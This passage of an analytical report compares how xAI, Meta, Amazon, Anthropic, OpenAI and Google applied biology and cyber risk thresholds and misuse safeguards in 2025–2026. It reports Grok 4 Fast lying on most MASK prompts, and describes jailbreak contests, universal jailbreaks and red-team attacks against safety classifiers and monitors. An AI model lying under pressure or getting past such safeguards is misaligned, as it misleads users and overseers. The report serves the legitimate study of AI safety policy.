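xAI's published results don't show whether Grok 4 met the limit. The model answered at most 1% of several thousand harmful requests, even with jailbreaks, but those requests showed clear intent to commit a crime. A question about growing a virus in cell culture need not show any intent, and xAI's filters are supposed to block it anyway. The model card gives no answer rate for the biology and chemistry benchmark on which xAI had set its limit. In a separate test of malicious tasks for AI agents, Grok 4 complied 14% of the time.

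Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, reports on its *Grok 4* page that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered through the same service, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft may not have tested the model with all of xAI's safeguards. Still, xAI's argument depended on safeguards, so a poor result on them matters more for Grok 4 than it would for a model that lacked the dangerous knowledge.

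### A limit that Grok 4 Fast exceeded

In September 2025 xAI published results for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker model. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model scored 39% on the altered protocols and 54.5% on the virology questions, somewhat below Grok 4 on both. xAI kept the same filters and again judged the risk low.

However, Grok 4 Fast exceeded xAI's other numerical limit, which was meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model. In its framework, xAI had said it would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. Grok 4 Fast lied 47% of the time with its reasoning switched on and 63% with it switched off. Adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the second figure only to 54%.

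xAI released the model with both modes and did not mention the limit in the model card. The framework does not specify which mode counts, so the company could argue that it had complied. But users could choose the mode that failed, and a limit that a developer can exceed without comment doesn't constrain it much.

### xAI's later thresholds

xAI had originally considered a limit on test scores. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) left space for a threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test and gave 15% as an example. If that figure was meant for a model without safeguards, Grok 4 scored four times as high. But xAI had offered it only as a placeholder, and never adopted it.

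xAI (2025) kept the 1-in-20 limit when it revised the framework in December. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as "appropriate for its capability threshold", although the framework then in force had no capability threshold for biology. By June the 1-in-20 limit was gone from the rules for accepting risk. xAI (2026) now refers there to "risk tiers" for each type of harm, without giving figures.

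In August 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) stated that the model was below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. xAI had avoided this kind of capability claim in 2025. The model card does not give the thresholds' values. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test without safeguards, while xAI had reported 55% for Grok 4 in April. If the two versions of the test were comparable, xAI placed Grok 4.6 below the thresholds even though it outscored Grok 4, the model whose biology capabilities had worried xAI most a year earlier.

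xAI also wrote that the results indicated limited help for "an already-trained actor". Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern people with only basic training, who probably have more to gain. A finding that a model offers little to a trained microbiologist doesn't settle whether it could help a novice.

Grok 4.6 is an example of a capable model that often refuses. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that Grok 4.6 scored near the top of its biology benchmarks. It was also the only model in LatchBio's tests to score above 50% both at refusing dangerous requests and at answering routine ones. In xAI's testing, it refused 90.7% of the most sensitive dual-use questions, so it did not refuse about 9 in 100. The old limit allowed fewer than 5 in 100, but these questions were not malicious, and xAI might not have counted all of them as restricted.

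### Meta and "uniquely" enabling harm

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, has three levels (Meta, 2025). A model's level depends on how much it would help someone carry out a "threat scenario", an essential step toward a catastrophe.

| Level | What the model would do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Uniquely enable" someone to carry out the scenario, in a way that Meta cannot mitigate | Stop development |
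| High | Provide "significant uplift" without enabling the scenario | Do not release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Provide no significant uplift | Release |

Of the three definitions, only the one for the critical level uses the word "uniquely". But Meta wrote that it based its thresholds in general on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. It also limited the whole framework to "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could already bring about at the same scale or cost "with existing tools and resources".

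Both phrases allow a rival's earlier release to lower a Meta model's classification. Suppose Meta builds a model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. That model could be critical if Meta finishes first. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model, Meta's would not uniquely enable the attack. If "existing tools" include the competitor's model, the outcome is also not net new, so it falls outside the framework and Meta's model would not reach even the high level.

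Meta did not explain either phrase clearly enough to rule out this reading. It had a second way to lower a critical rating. If a model enabled a threat scenario, Meta would look for other obstacles to the catastrophe, add scenarios to cover them, and reassess the model.

A relative threshold makes sense when anyone can already download an equally capable model, because one more adds little danger. The case for it is much weaker when the rival model is available only through its developer's servers. That developer can tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but Meta can't recall weights it has published.

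Meta released Llama 4, its main model of 2025, in April of that year. The model card describes chemical and biological tests but does not give their results. It states a conclusion only for cyberattacks, where Meta found that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophe. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the chemical and biological results supported Meta's decision to release the model.

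### The Code World Model comparison

Meta applied a relative threshold to Code World Model, a fairly small open-weight model for programming. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), first published in September 2025, compares the model with three other open-weight models (Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) on the same cybersecurity, chemistry and biology tests. Meta rated Code World Model moderate because it generally did no better than the others.

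The cybersecurity results were as follows:

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully broken into, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program-exploitation challenges solved, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

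These scores would support a low rating even without the comparison. No model broke into any of the ten practice machines, even though Meta told the models which kinds of weakness the machines had and gave them the result of any step they failed.

In biology and chemistry, Meta reasoned that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe because similar open models did as well or better. This comparison is decent evidence about the effect of one more release, but it doesn't show that any of the four models is below a fixed threshold. One of them was Meta's own Llama 4, so Meta was judging a later release partly against an earlier one of its own.

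Meta also tested the model without first retraining it to be more dangerous, a step OpenAI had taken with gpt-oss in August. It assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. This is an optimistic assumption for an open-weight model, because one skilled person can retrain it and share the result with everyone. Meta acknowledged that tests of retrained models were valuable and said it intended to explore them.

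Meta did more for Code World Model than its framework clearly required, since the framework covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But Code World Model was much less capable than the strongest models of 2025, so its moderate rating doesn't show how Meta would have classified a model like o3 or Claude Opus 4.

### Meta's 2026 models

In April 2026, Meta mostly stopped basing its risk classifications on what rivals had released. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, an outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". That baseline resembles those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used in 2025. A model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whether or not another model could do the same. Only one of the two definitions of the critical level still uses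 the phrase "uniquely enable".

The first models that Meta assessed under the new framework got a different result from Code World Model. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found elevated chemical and biological risk in Muse Spark before safeguards were applied. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* specifies that Meta could not rule out high risk in this area for either Muse Spark or the Contemplating version. By July 2026, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had extended that finding to cybersecurity. Meta released all three models after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

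These designations are precautionary, similar to the one Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes Muse Spark as more capable than its previous generation, which probably explains part of the change. But Meta changed its definition of high risk at the same time, so the new result can't be attributed to capability alone. Under the old wording, Meta could have argued that rivals' models already made the same harms possible.

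### Amazon and the developers without determinations

Amazon, one of the twelve companies on METR's list of published frameworks, sets its CBRN threshold at a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon by providing help materially beyond other public research and tools. In July 2025 Amazon published an evaluation of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, based on automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift studies. Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release under its framework.

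This is a conventional determination about capability, and it gives outsiders more information than xAI's answer rates do. But Amazon's baseline has some of the same weakness as Meta's old one. If "public tools" include other companies' chatbots, then the stronger those chatbots are, the easier it is for Amazon to find that its own model adds little.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral were not on METR's list in December 2025. DeepSeek had published a safety assessment of its R1 model in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, and rated the model about as safe as GPT-4o. The assessment mainly covered how R1 responds to harmful requests. Like xAI's answer rate, it doesn't establish how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals. This limitation matters more for R1 than for Grok 4, because anyone can download R1 and retrain it.

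Some of the evidence about what DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models can do in biology comes from their competitors. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and Meta included Qwen3-Coder in its tests of virology and high-risk laboratory work. These results give a rough idea of the models' abilities, but OpenAI and Meta produced them to decide whether to release their own models, not to judge whether Alibaba's or DeepSeek's were dangerous.

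The missing determinations also affect companies that do publish them. Meta used an Alibaba model as part of its standard for an acceptable release, although Alibaba had published no threshold that the model had to stay below. When a threshold is set relative to other developers' models, the release of a stronger model by a developer with no published safety policy can change how a competitor classifies its own.

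## Would each developer's rule have given the same answer for its rivals' models?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would probably have given different answers for o3. OpenAI left the model below High in April 2025, but Anthropic's rule, applied to what OpenAI published about it, would have called for ASL-3. For most of the other models, outsiders can't tell what a rival's rule would have produced, because OpenAI and Google left unclear cases to their own judgment.

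The table below applies the developers' mid-2025 biology rules to the published evidence about eight models. Some of those rules have since changed, and Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In the Anthropic and OpenAI columns, "yes" means the company would have treated the model as having reached the company's threshold, even if only as a precaution. Entries marked "actual" are the companies' decisions about their own models, and the others are inferences.

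| Model | Anthropic: treat as CBRN-3? | OpenAI: treat as High? | Google: alert reached? | Google: CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | No (actual) | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | Yes (actual) | Yes | Cannot tell |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Yes (actual) | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No (actual) | No (actual) |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Yes | Cannot tell | Yes (actual) | Cannot tell (actual in August; "no" by November) |
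| Claude Opus 4 | Yes (actual) | Cannot tell | Yes | Cannot tell |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No (actual) | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Grok 4 | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

### How the rules produce these answers

Anthropic's column has the most definite answers because Anthropic's policy covered what to do when the company was unsure. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic's staff had to show that they had considered the main threats, that tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and that a realistic attacker could not draw those skills out with better prompting, tools or further training. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If they could not make this case, ASL-3 applied.

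o3 would very likely have failed Anthropic's rule, because OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of the threshold and so couldn't also argue that o3 was comfortably below it. The main doubt is how strictly Anthropic applied the rule. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 despite two middling virology scores, so it might have found reasons to clear o3 too, although it never described Sonnet 4 as on the cusp.

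ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Deep Think are easier to judge, because their own developers could not rule out that they had reached thresholds that require at least as much harm as Anthropic's. For Grok 4, the answer is yes by default, because xAI published biology scores above those of human experts and no evidence that the model couldn't help a novice.

Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below even its alert threshold. But Google's critical capability level requires mass casualties, so a model could be well below it and still be close to Anthropic's threshold. In August 2025, Google DeepMind had no internal open-ended tests for chemical risks and relied on outside testers to cover them. Anthropic might have accepted Google's argument or asked for more evidence.

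In the OpenAI column, every entry for another company's model is "cannot tell". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could treat a borderline model as High or leave it below High, and the company did both within three months. OpenAI would probably have left Claude Opus 4 below High by the standard it applied to o3 in April, but would probably have treated it as High by the standard it applied to ChatGPT agent in July.

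The two inferred "yes" entries for Google's alert are the least certain in the table. Google issued the alert for Deep Think mainly because experts estimated that the model gave substantial uplift in some parts of an attack. Anthropic's experts reached a similar view of Opus 4. OpenAI's experts expected ChatGPT agent to most help people with some laboratory experience, and such a person can count as Google's "low-resourced actor" because that definition does not mention education. But Google never published the level of uplift that triggers an alert. Google could not say in August whether Deep Think had reached the CCL, even though it had far more evidence about that model than outsiders have about the others.

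### Why o3 and Claude Opus 4 came out differently

Opus 4 and o3 came out five weeks apart, and o3 was, if anything, stronger in general ability. Several differences between the companies might help explain why only Opus 4 got the stricter designation, some much more than others.

The companies' definitions of a novice explain little about why their rules might give different answers. OpenAI's novice has a "relevant" technical background, while Anthropic's needs only a scientific one, so OpenAI's starts slightly closer to being able to make a weapon. OpenAI's novice therefore needs less help to succeed but also gains less from a model, so it isn't clear which company's threshold is easier to reach.

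More importantly, neither company said how many novices a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 revision, objected that High might mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 100,000 novices tried to make a weapon, ten would succeed in the first case and all of them in the second. Two companies could therefore agree on what o3 can do but disagree about whether it crosses the threshold, though nothing published shows whether this happened.

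The comparison baseline does not explain the difference either. OpenAI's baseline is 2021 and Anthropic's is 2023. The older baseline should make OpenAI's threshold easier to reach, yet OpenAI judged its model to be below the threshold. Chatbots were arguably part of the online resources of 2023, but the control group in Anthropic's trial had only basic internet resources. OpenAI's main tests of o3 compared the model with scientists, not with novices using the tools of 2021.

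The baseline would matter much more under some other developers' rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, and Amazon makes a similar comparison. By that standard, Opus 4 might have added very little because o3 was already on the market.

The burden of proof is the best-supported explanation. Suppose each company had seen a 30% chance that its model was over the threshold. Anthropic would have had to apply ASL-3, because 30% is far too high for a model that is supposed to be safely below the threshold. OpenAI could have concluded that its model was probably not High and released it as such. The companies' public statements fit this explanation, since both described a model close to the threshold and neither claimed to know that it had crossed.

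Anthropic's version of the rule is easy to justify. If failing to protect a dangerous model would do M in damage, and protecting a harmless one would cost C, then protection that works is worth its cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds C/M. If the damage would be twenty times the cost, the company should protect any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. OpenAI's framework allows this reasoning but does not require it. In June 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, which is a reason for a margin of safety.

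Anthropic's policy already required such a margin, partly because someone might steal a model and retrain it in the following months. OpenAI did not require a margin.

The companies also differed in how hard they tried to draw out what the models could do. Both tested versions without refusals, and OpenAI also tried special training, prompting and supporting software where it considered them relevant. However, Anthropic gave its decision-makers every score from any snapshot of its model, an approach it called conservative. If OpenAI had judged o3 by its best-scoring variant, o3 would have counted as beating the median expert on the laboratory protocol questions, though that variant may have found answers online.

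A larger difference was that Anthropic tested its model with people. Its novice trial and expert interviews produced much of the evidence against clearing Opus 4, and OpenAI published nothing similar for o3. OpenAI gave the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute early access to test o3's biological and other capabilities, but its system card does not include their findings.

Experts spent hours or days probing Anthropic's Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Google's Deep Think, and all three models ended up with precautionary protections. Google did not put Gemini 2.5 Pro through the expert exercise it later added for Deep Think, and that model stayed below the alert threshold. Closer study may reveal worrying abilities that benchmarks miss, but companies may also study a model more closely because they are already worried about it. Claude Sonnet 4 went through the same human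 trial as Opus 4 and was cleared, so close study doesn't always lead to protections. These cases are a reason to doubt that o3 was tested as thoroughly, but we can't infer from them what a more thorough test would have found.

OpenAI's framework covers deployments, so adding a major feature to an existing model can prompt a new assessment. Anthropic's covers models, including ones it only stores. This difference could explain why OpenAI treated an o3-like model as High once it had better tools in ChatGPT agent. But it hardly matters for comparing o3 with Opus 4, because both companies were judging a model with tools. At its release, o3 could already browse the web and run code, and the participants in Anthropic's trial used Opus 4 with its research tools.

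The last possible cause is whether the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had prepared its protections before it released Opus 4, while OpenAI was still building its own when it released o3. Anthropic's policy would have allowed temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers, if its full protections had not been ready. All three companies made their first precautionary designations in biology when they were in a position to do so. This is suggestive but only circumstantial evidence about why OpenAI judged o3 as it did.

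### The same comparison for hacking

Cybersecurity is a useful check on this explanation because the three companies' rules differed even more there, yet their findings did not conflict. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in 2025. Its policy said cyber operations required "significant investigation" and might one day need stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to consult experts and test its models, before or after release, but no cyber test result would have triggered ASL-3. The table therefore covers only the other two companies' rules.

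| Model | OpenAI: High? | Google: alert reached? | Google: either CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No (actual) | Cannot tell | No |
| ChatGPT agent | No (actual) | Cannot tell | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Yes (actual) | No (actual) |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | No | Yes (actual) | No (actual) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, whether by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Google's thresholds concern the cost of attacks, and neither company's thresholds can be converted exactly into the other's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's wording "pretty vague".

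The test results make the conversion less important. OpenAI gave o3 two simulated networks to break into, one resembling a small online shop. The model had to find the weaknesses itself and use them in the right order. It failed on both, even with a rough plan from OpenAI, and succeeded only when given part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

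A model with these results would almost certainly have been below Google's CCLs as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think were similarly weak on realistic tasks, failing most of Google's hardest autonomous challenges, so they would probably have been below OpenAI's High threshold. This is less certain for the part of OpenAI's definition about finding vulnerabilities, because Google did not test that in the same way.

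The companies responded differently to models nearing their danger thresholds. Google responded to the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro with more testing and faster work on safeguards, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's o3 solved 59% of the company's professional-level challenges within 12 attempts at each, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved half of the hard challenges in Google's key skills benchmark. The two sets of challenges were different, but o3 might well have reached Google's alert. OpenAI recorded o3 as below High, though it noted that the model was better at autonomous cyber operations than its earlier models.

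The cyber results support the view that the burden of proof was decisive in biology. Models plainly failed the cyber tasks that a dangerous model would have to complete, so it mattered little where the burden of proof lay. In biology, no one could safely test a model on a complete attack, and the models did well on many of the substitute tests. That left the evidence inconclusive, so the companies' different rules for inconclusive evidence mattered.

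### Did the companies converge?

There is a good case that developers applied their thresholds consistently. Between 22 May and 1 August, three competitors each decided that they could not rule out the same kind of danger, and each protected its model as a precaution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), published ten days before the first of these decisions, had recommended judging a model on several kinds of evidence together, which is broadly what all three companies did.

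But the dates would look much the same if each company had acted when its protections were ready. If all three had been using one capability threshold, stronger models should generally have reached it before weaker ones. Instead, Opus 4 got stronger protections while o3, which was already on sale and stronger in general ability, stayed below High. That order could still be right if Opus 4 was more skilled in biology, but OpenAI's published results don't show that it was. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly what combination of evidence would show that a model had reached a threshold.

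Those who think the decisions diverged can point to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the last of which had no determination. A defender of the companies could reply that no one should expect private firms with different tests to set a new threshold at exactly the same level. Opus 4 and o3 were only a few months of progress apart in general ability, and OpenAI treated a similar model as High three months after releasing o3. This is a small disagreement compared with those in many industries, which take years to agree on a safety standard.

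That reply is persuasive about the direction the companies were moving in, but less so about o3, because OpenAI never changed its determination for that model. If the difference had been only one of timing, OpenAI could have reclassified o3 in July, when it still offered the model and had the protections available. By August the three companies were handling new leading models similarly, but they had not agreed on a standard under which they would all classify a given model the same way.

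### What a laboratory trial later found

The best later evidence about what these models could do for a novice comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In an eight-week trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet but no AI, and the other 77 had the internet and AI models.

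The second group could use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the safety filters switched off. These included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, o3 and the Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available near the end. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or instruction in the techniques, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

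The main measure was whether someone completed the three middle tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

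Slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it on the main measure, but the difference was not significant. The other results were more favourable to the models. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit.

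The participants' experience helps explain why they had so little success with models that scored well on benchmarks. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. A novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

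The trial suggests that Anthropic's written exercise, in which people with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, overstated how much the model would help a novice in practice. Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.3 times for the whole sequence of tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. A gain of 1.4 times on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.7 times if the tasks were independent, but a skilled participant tends to do better at all of them. The trial did not test planning how to acquire a weapon, however, which is a different task from laboratory work.

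### Why the result does not show that caution was wrong

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

The trial also tested a milder threat than the one in the companies' thresholds. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study between sessions, while Anthropic's policy assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year. Of the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although a determined attacker would probably learn to use every feature that helped. In other ways the trial was easier than an attack, because it provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some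 of the work, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

A precautionary designation is a decision about what to do while the answer is unknown. Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 would greatly help novices, and the trial was still months from producing any results when the model came out. Such a decision is not a mistake just because the feared harm turns out not to happen. The trial's main result does not count heavily against the decision, because it showed neither that a large effect was very unlikely nor that Anthropic could have learned this in May.

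The trial lends some support to OpenAI's belief that o3 was not yet over the High threshold, and to Google's later conclusion that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. It suggests that none of the models was truly dangerous in mid-2025, at least for an ordinary novice doing laboratory work. But it favours Anthropic's approach to deciding whether to protect them, because even a trial of this size could not rule out a more than twofold benefit.

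Nothing in the results justifies treating o3 and Opus 4 differently. The participants could switch freely between the companies' models, so the trial can't show which of the two helped more. It also can't show how much help a novice would get from the far more capable models of late 2026.

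## Did similar determinations bring similar safeguards?

Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were all released with extra safeguards because their developers could not rule out that they were dangerous. The safeguards against misuse were broadly similar, but the security requirements differed. Anthropic added more than 100 controls to make its models harder to steal, while Google DeepMind's framework required only security the company already had. OpenAI's framework required many security practices, but the company never said plainly whether it had met them.

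### Protection against misuse

All three companies expected an attacker to need a model's help repeatedly over a long period. They therefore worried less about a single bad answer than about a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any question in a subject. Anthropic did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
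|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time blocking | Classifiers on prompts and answers, at first for biological weapons only | A biology filter, then a reasoning model that judges the content, on all of the agent's traffic | Unspecified "model-level and system-level interventions" for CBRN, plus rate limits |
| Slower monitoring | Stronger offline classifiers; contractors who watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks | Automated and human review of conversations; a watch on social media | Automated flagging, then human review, including by CBRN specialists |
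| Account enforcement | Part of the ordinary ASL-2 protections | Bans, with reports to the police in extreme cases | Limits on abusive accounts, or closure |
| Bug bounty | $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak | Open to researchers by invitation or application | None mentioned |
| Access for vetted users | Exemptions from some of the blocking | In preparation at launch | None mentioned |

Anthropic's classifiers are separate language models that scan Claude's inputs and outputs. The CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at launch Anthropic added no new filter for requests for help with those, relying only on Claude's ordinary refusal training and monitoring. Anthropic said it was considering whether to extend the classifiers.

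OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. In its framework, OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but the filter it describes passes a conversation on for closer inspection only if it concerns biology. Google DeepMind said its interventions covered all CBRN attacks, but described them too generally for outsiders to tell how they worked.

OpenAI's biology safeguards covered more than Anthropic's. OpenAI wanted to stop the model from helping experts as well as novices with known threats, although its High threshold concerns only novices. It also trained the model never to give detailed, actionable help with "high risk dual use biology", a category that can include work on vaccines and medicines. Anthropic aimed to block only a narrow range of harmful information. Legitimate scientists therefore needed special access more at OpenAI, whose access programme was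 not yet ready, than at Anthropic, which already had one.

### What the tests showed

The best evidence for Anthropic's classifiers comes from a test of an earlier version. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the safeguards on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Their answers usually contained less detail than an unprotected model would have given, partly because the four moved on as soon as they passed a question.

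These results are only a rough guide to Claude Opus 4's safeguards. The contest's classifiers guarded against chemical weapons, while the ones Anthropic released guarded against biological weapons. The released classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust.

Anthropic tested the classifiers it was about to release, mostly with automated attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques. They also stopped 98.3% of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system. But defenders have usually had the chance to prepare for known attacks, so these figures are better evidence of protection against careless attackers than inventive ones. Anthropic's bounty and other testing also found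 a few new jailbreaks that could extract relevant information, though the answers were usually much worse than those of an unguarded model.

OpenAI published separate results for each layer of its defences:

| Layer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates | Safe response to 87.9% |
| Safety training | Adversarial prompts resembling real traffic | Safe response to 96.9% |
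| Biology filter | Sample representing ordinary traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Borderline cases and earlier successful jailbreaks | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |

If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the hardest requests would get through. The true figure could be higher, because prompts that deceive the model may also deceive the monitor. It could also be lower for ordinary attackers, since OpenAI chose difficult cases. About 35% of what the monitor flagged in that test was harmless.

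People also attacked the whole system. Sixteen biologists made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, using non-public information about the safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses, but judged it more resistant than other models it had tested similarly. OpenAI fixed the seven attacks the institute found. For each of the biologists' 16 submissions, it either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

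Blocking every known attack is good practice, but it doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to find the next one. Anthropic's contest produced a figure for this in hours, though for a different system. OpenAI planned to send its updated version back to the institute for more testing.

Both companies also studied how much uplift an attacker might still get. Anthropic's internal study of one jailbreak added to the evidence that even a successful jailbreak can make the model much less useful. OpenAI hired people with scientific backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes, each on producing a different dangerous biological agent. They took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and the other without any language model. The average score on the first quiz was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it, and on the second it was 36.9% with and 37.8% without. The results are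 fairly strong evidence against a large benefit, which OpenAI designed the study to detect. They are compatible with a moderate one, since the margins of error allow a gain of roughly 15 points on the first quiz and 11 on the second.

Google DeepMind published no comparable figures. It said specialists continually tested its protections against universal and narrower jailbreaks, and used the results to improve them. Deep Think scored better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on automated tests of ordinary harmful content, but those tests cover subjects such as harassment and medical advice, and provide little evidence of how the model handles weapons-related content.

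### How each company argued that this was enough

Anthropic had promised to make a model under ASL-3 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capabilities. It took this to mean finding the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way, and it conceded that the promise could be read more strictly. The looser reading is sensible because no filter stops everything, but Anthropic interpreted its own standard before finding that it had met it.

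Anthropic then analyzed seven ways an attacker might get sustained help, including buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a vetted customer's access and stealing the weights. It thought the greatest danger was a jailbreak that anyone could find online. It expected an effective one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because it would quickly notice and fix the weakness.

This claim is unusually concrete, and outsiders can argue with it. One day in five to ten is 36 to 73 days a year. Such interruptions are a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs continuous advice for months, but a much smaller one for an attacker who can collect a good plan in a day and work from it afterwards. Anthropic admitted that it could not say with confidence how likely the second kind of attack was, and that its protection against such attacks was weaker.

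The estimate depends on fast repairs, and Anthropic had some evidence that it could make them. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of an old contest, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and testing it took one or two more, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with the share rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology problems.

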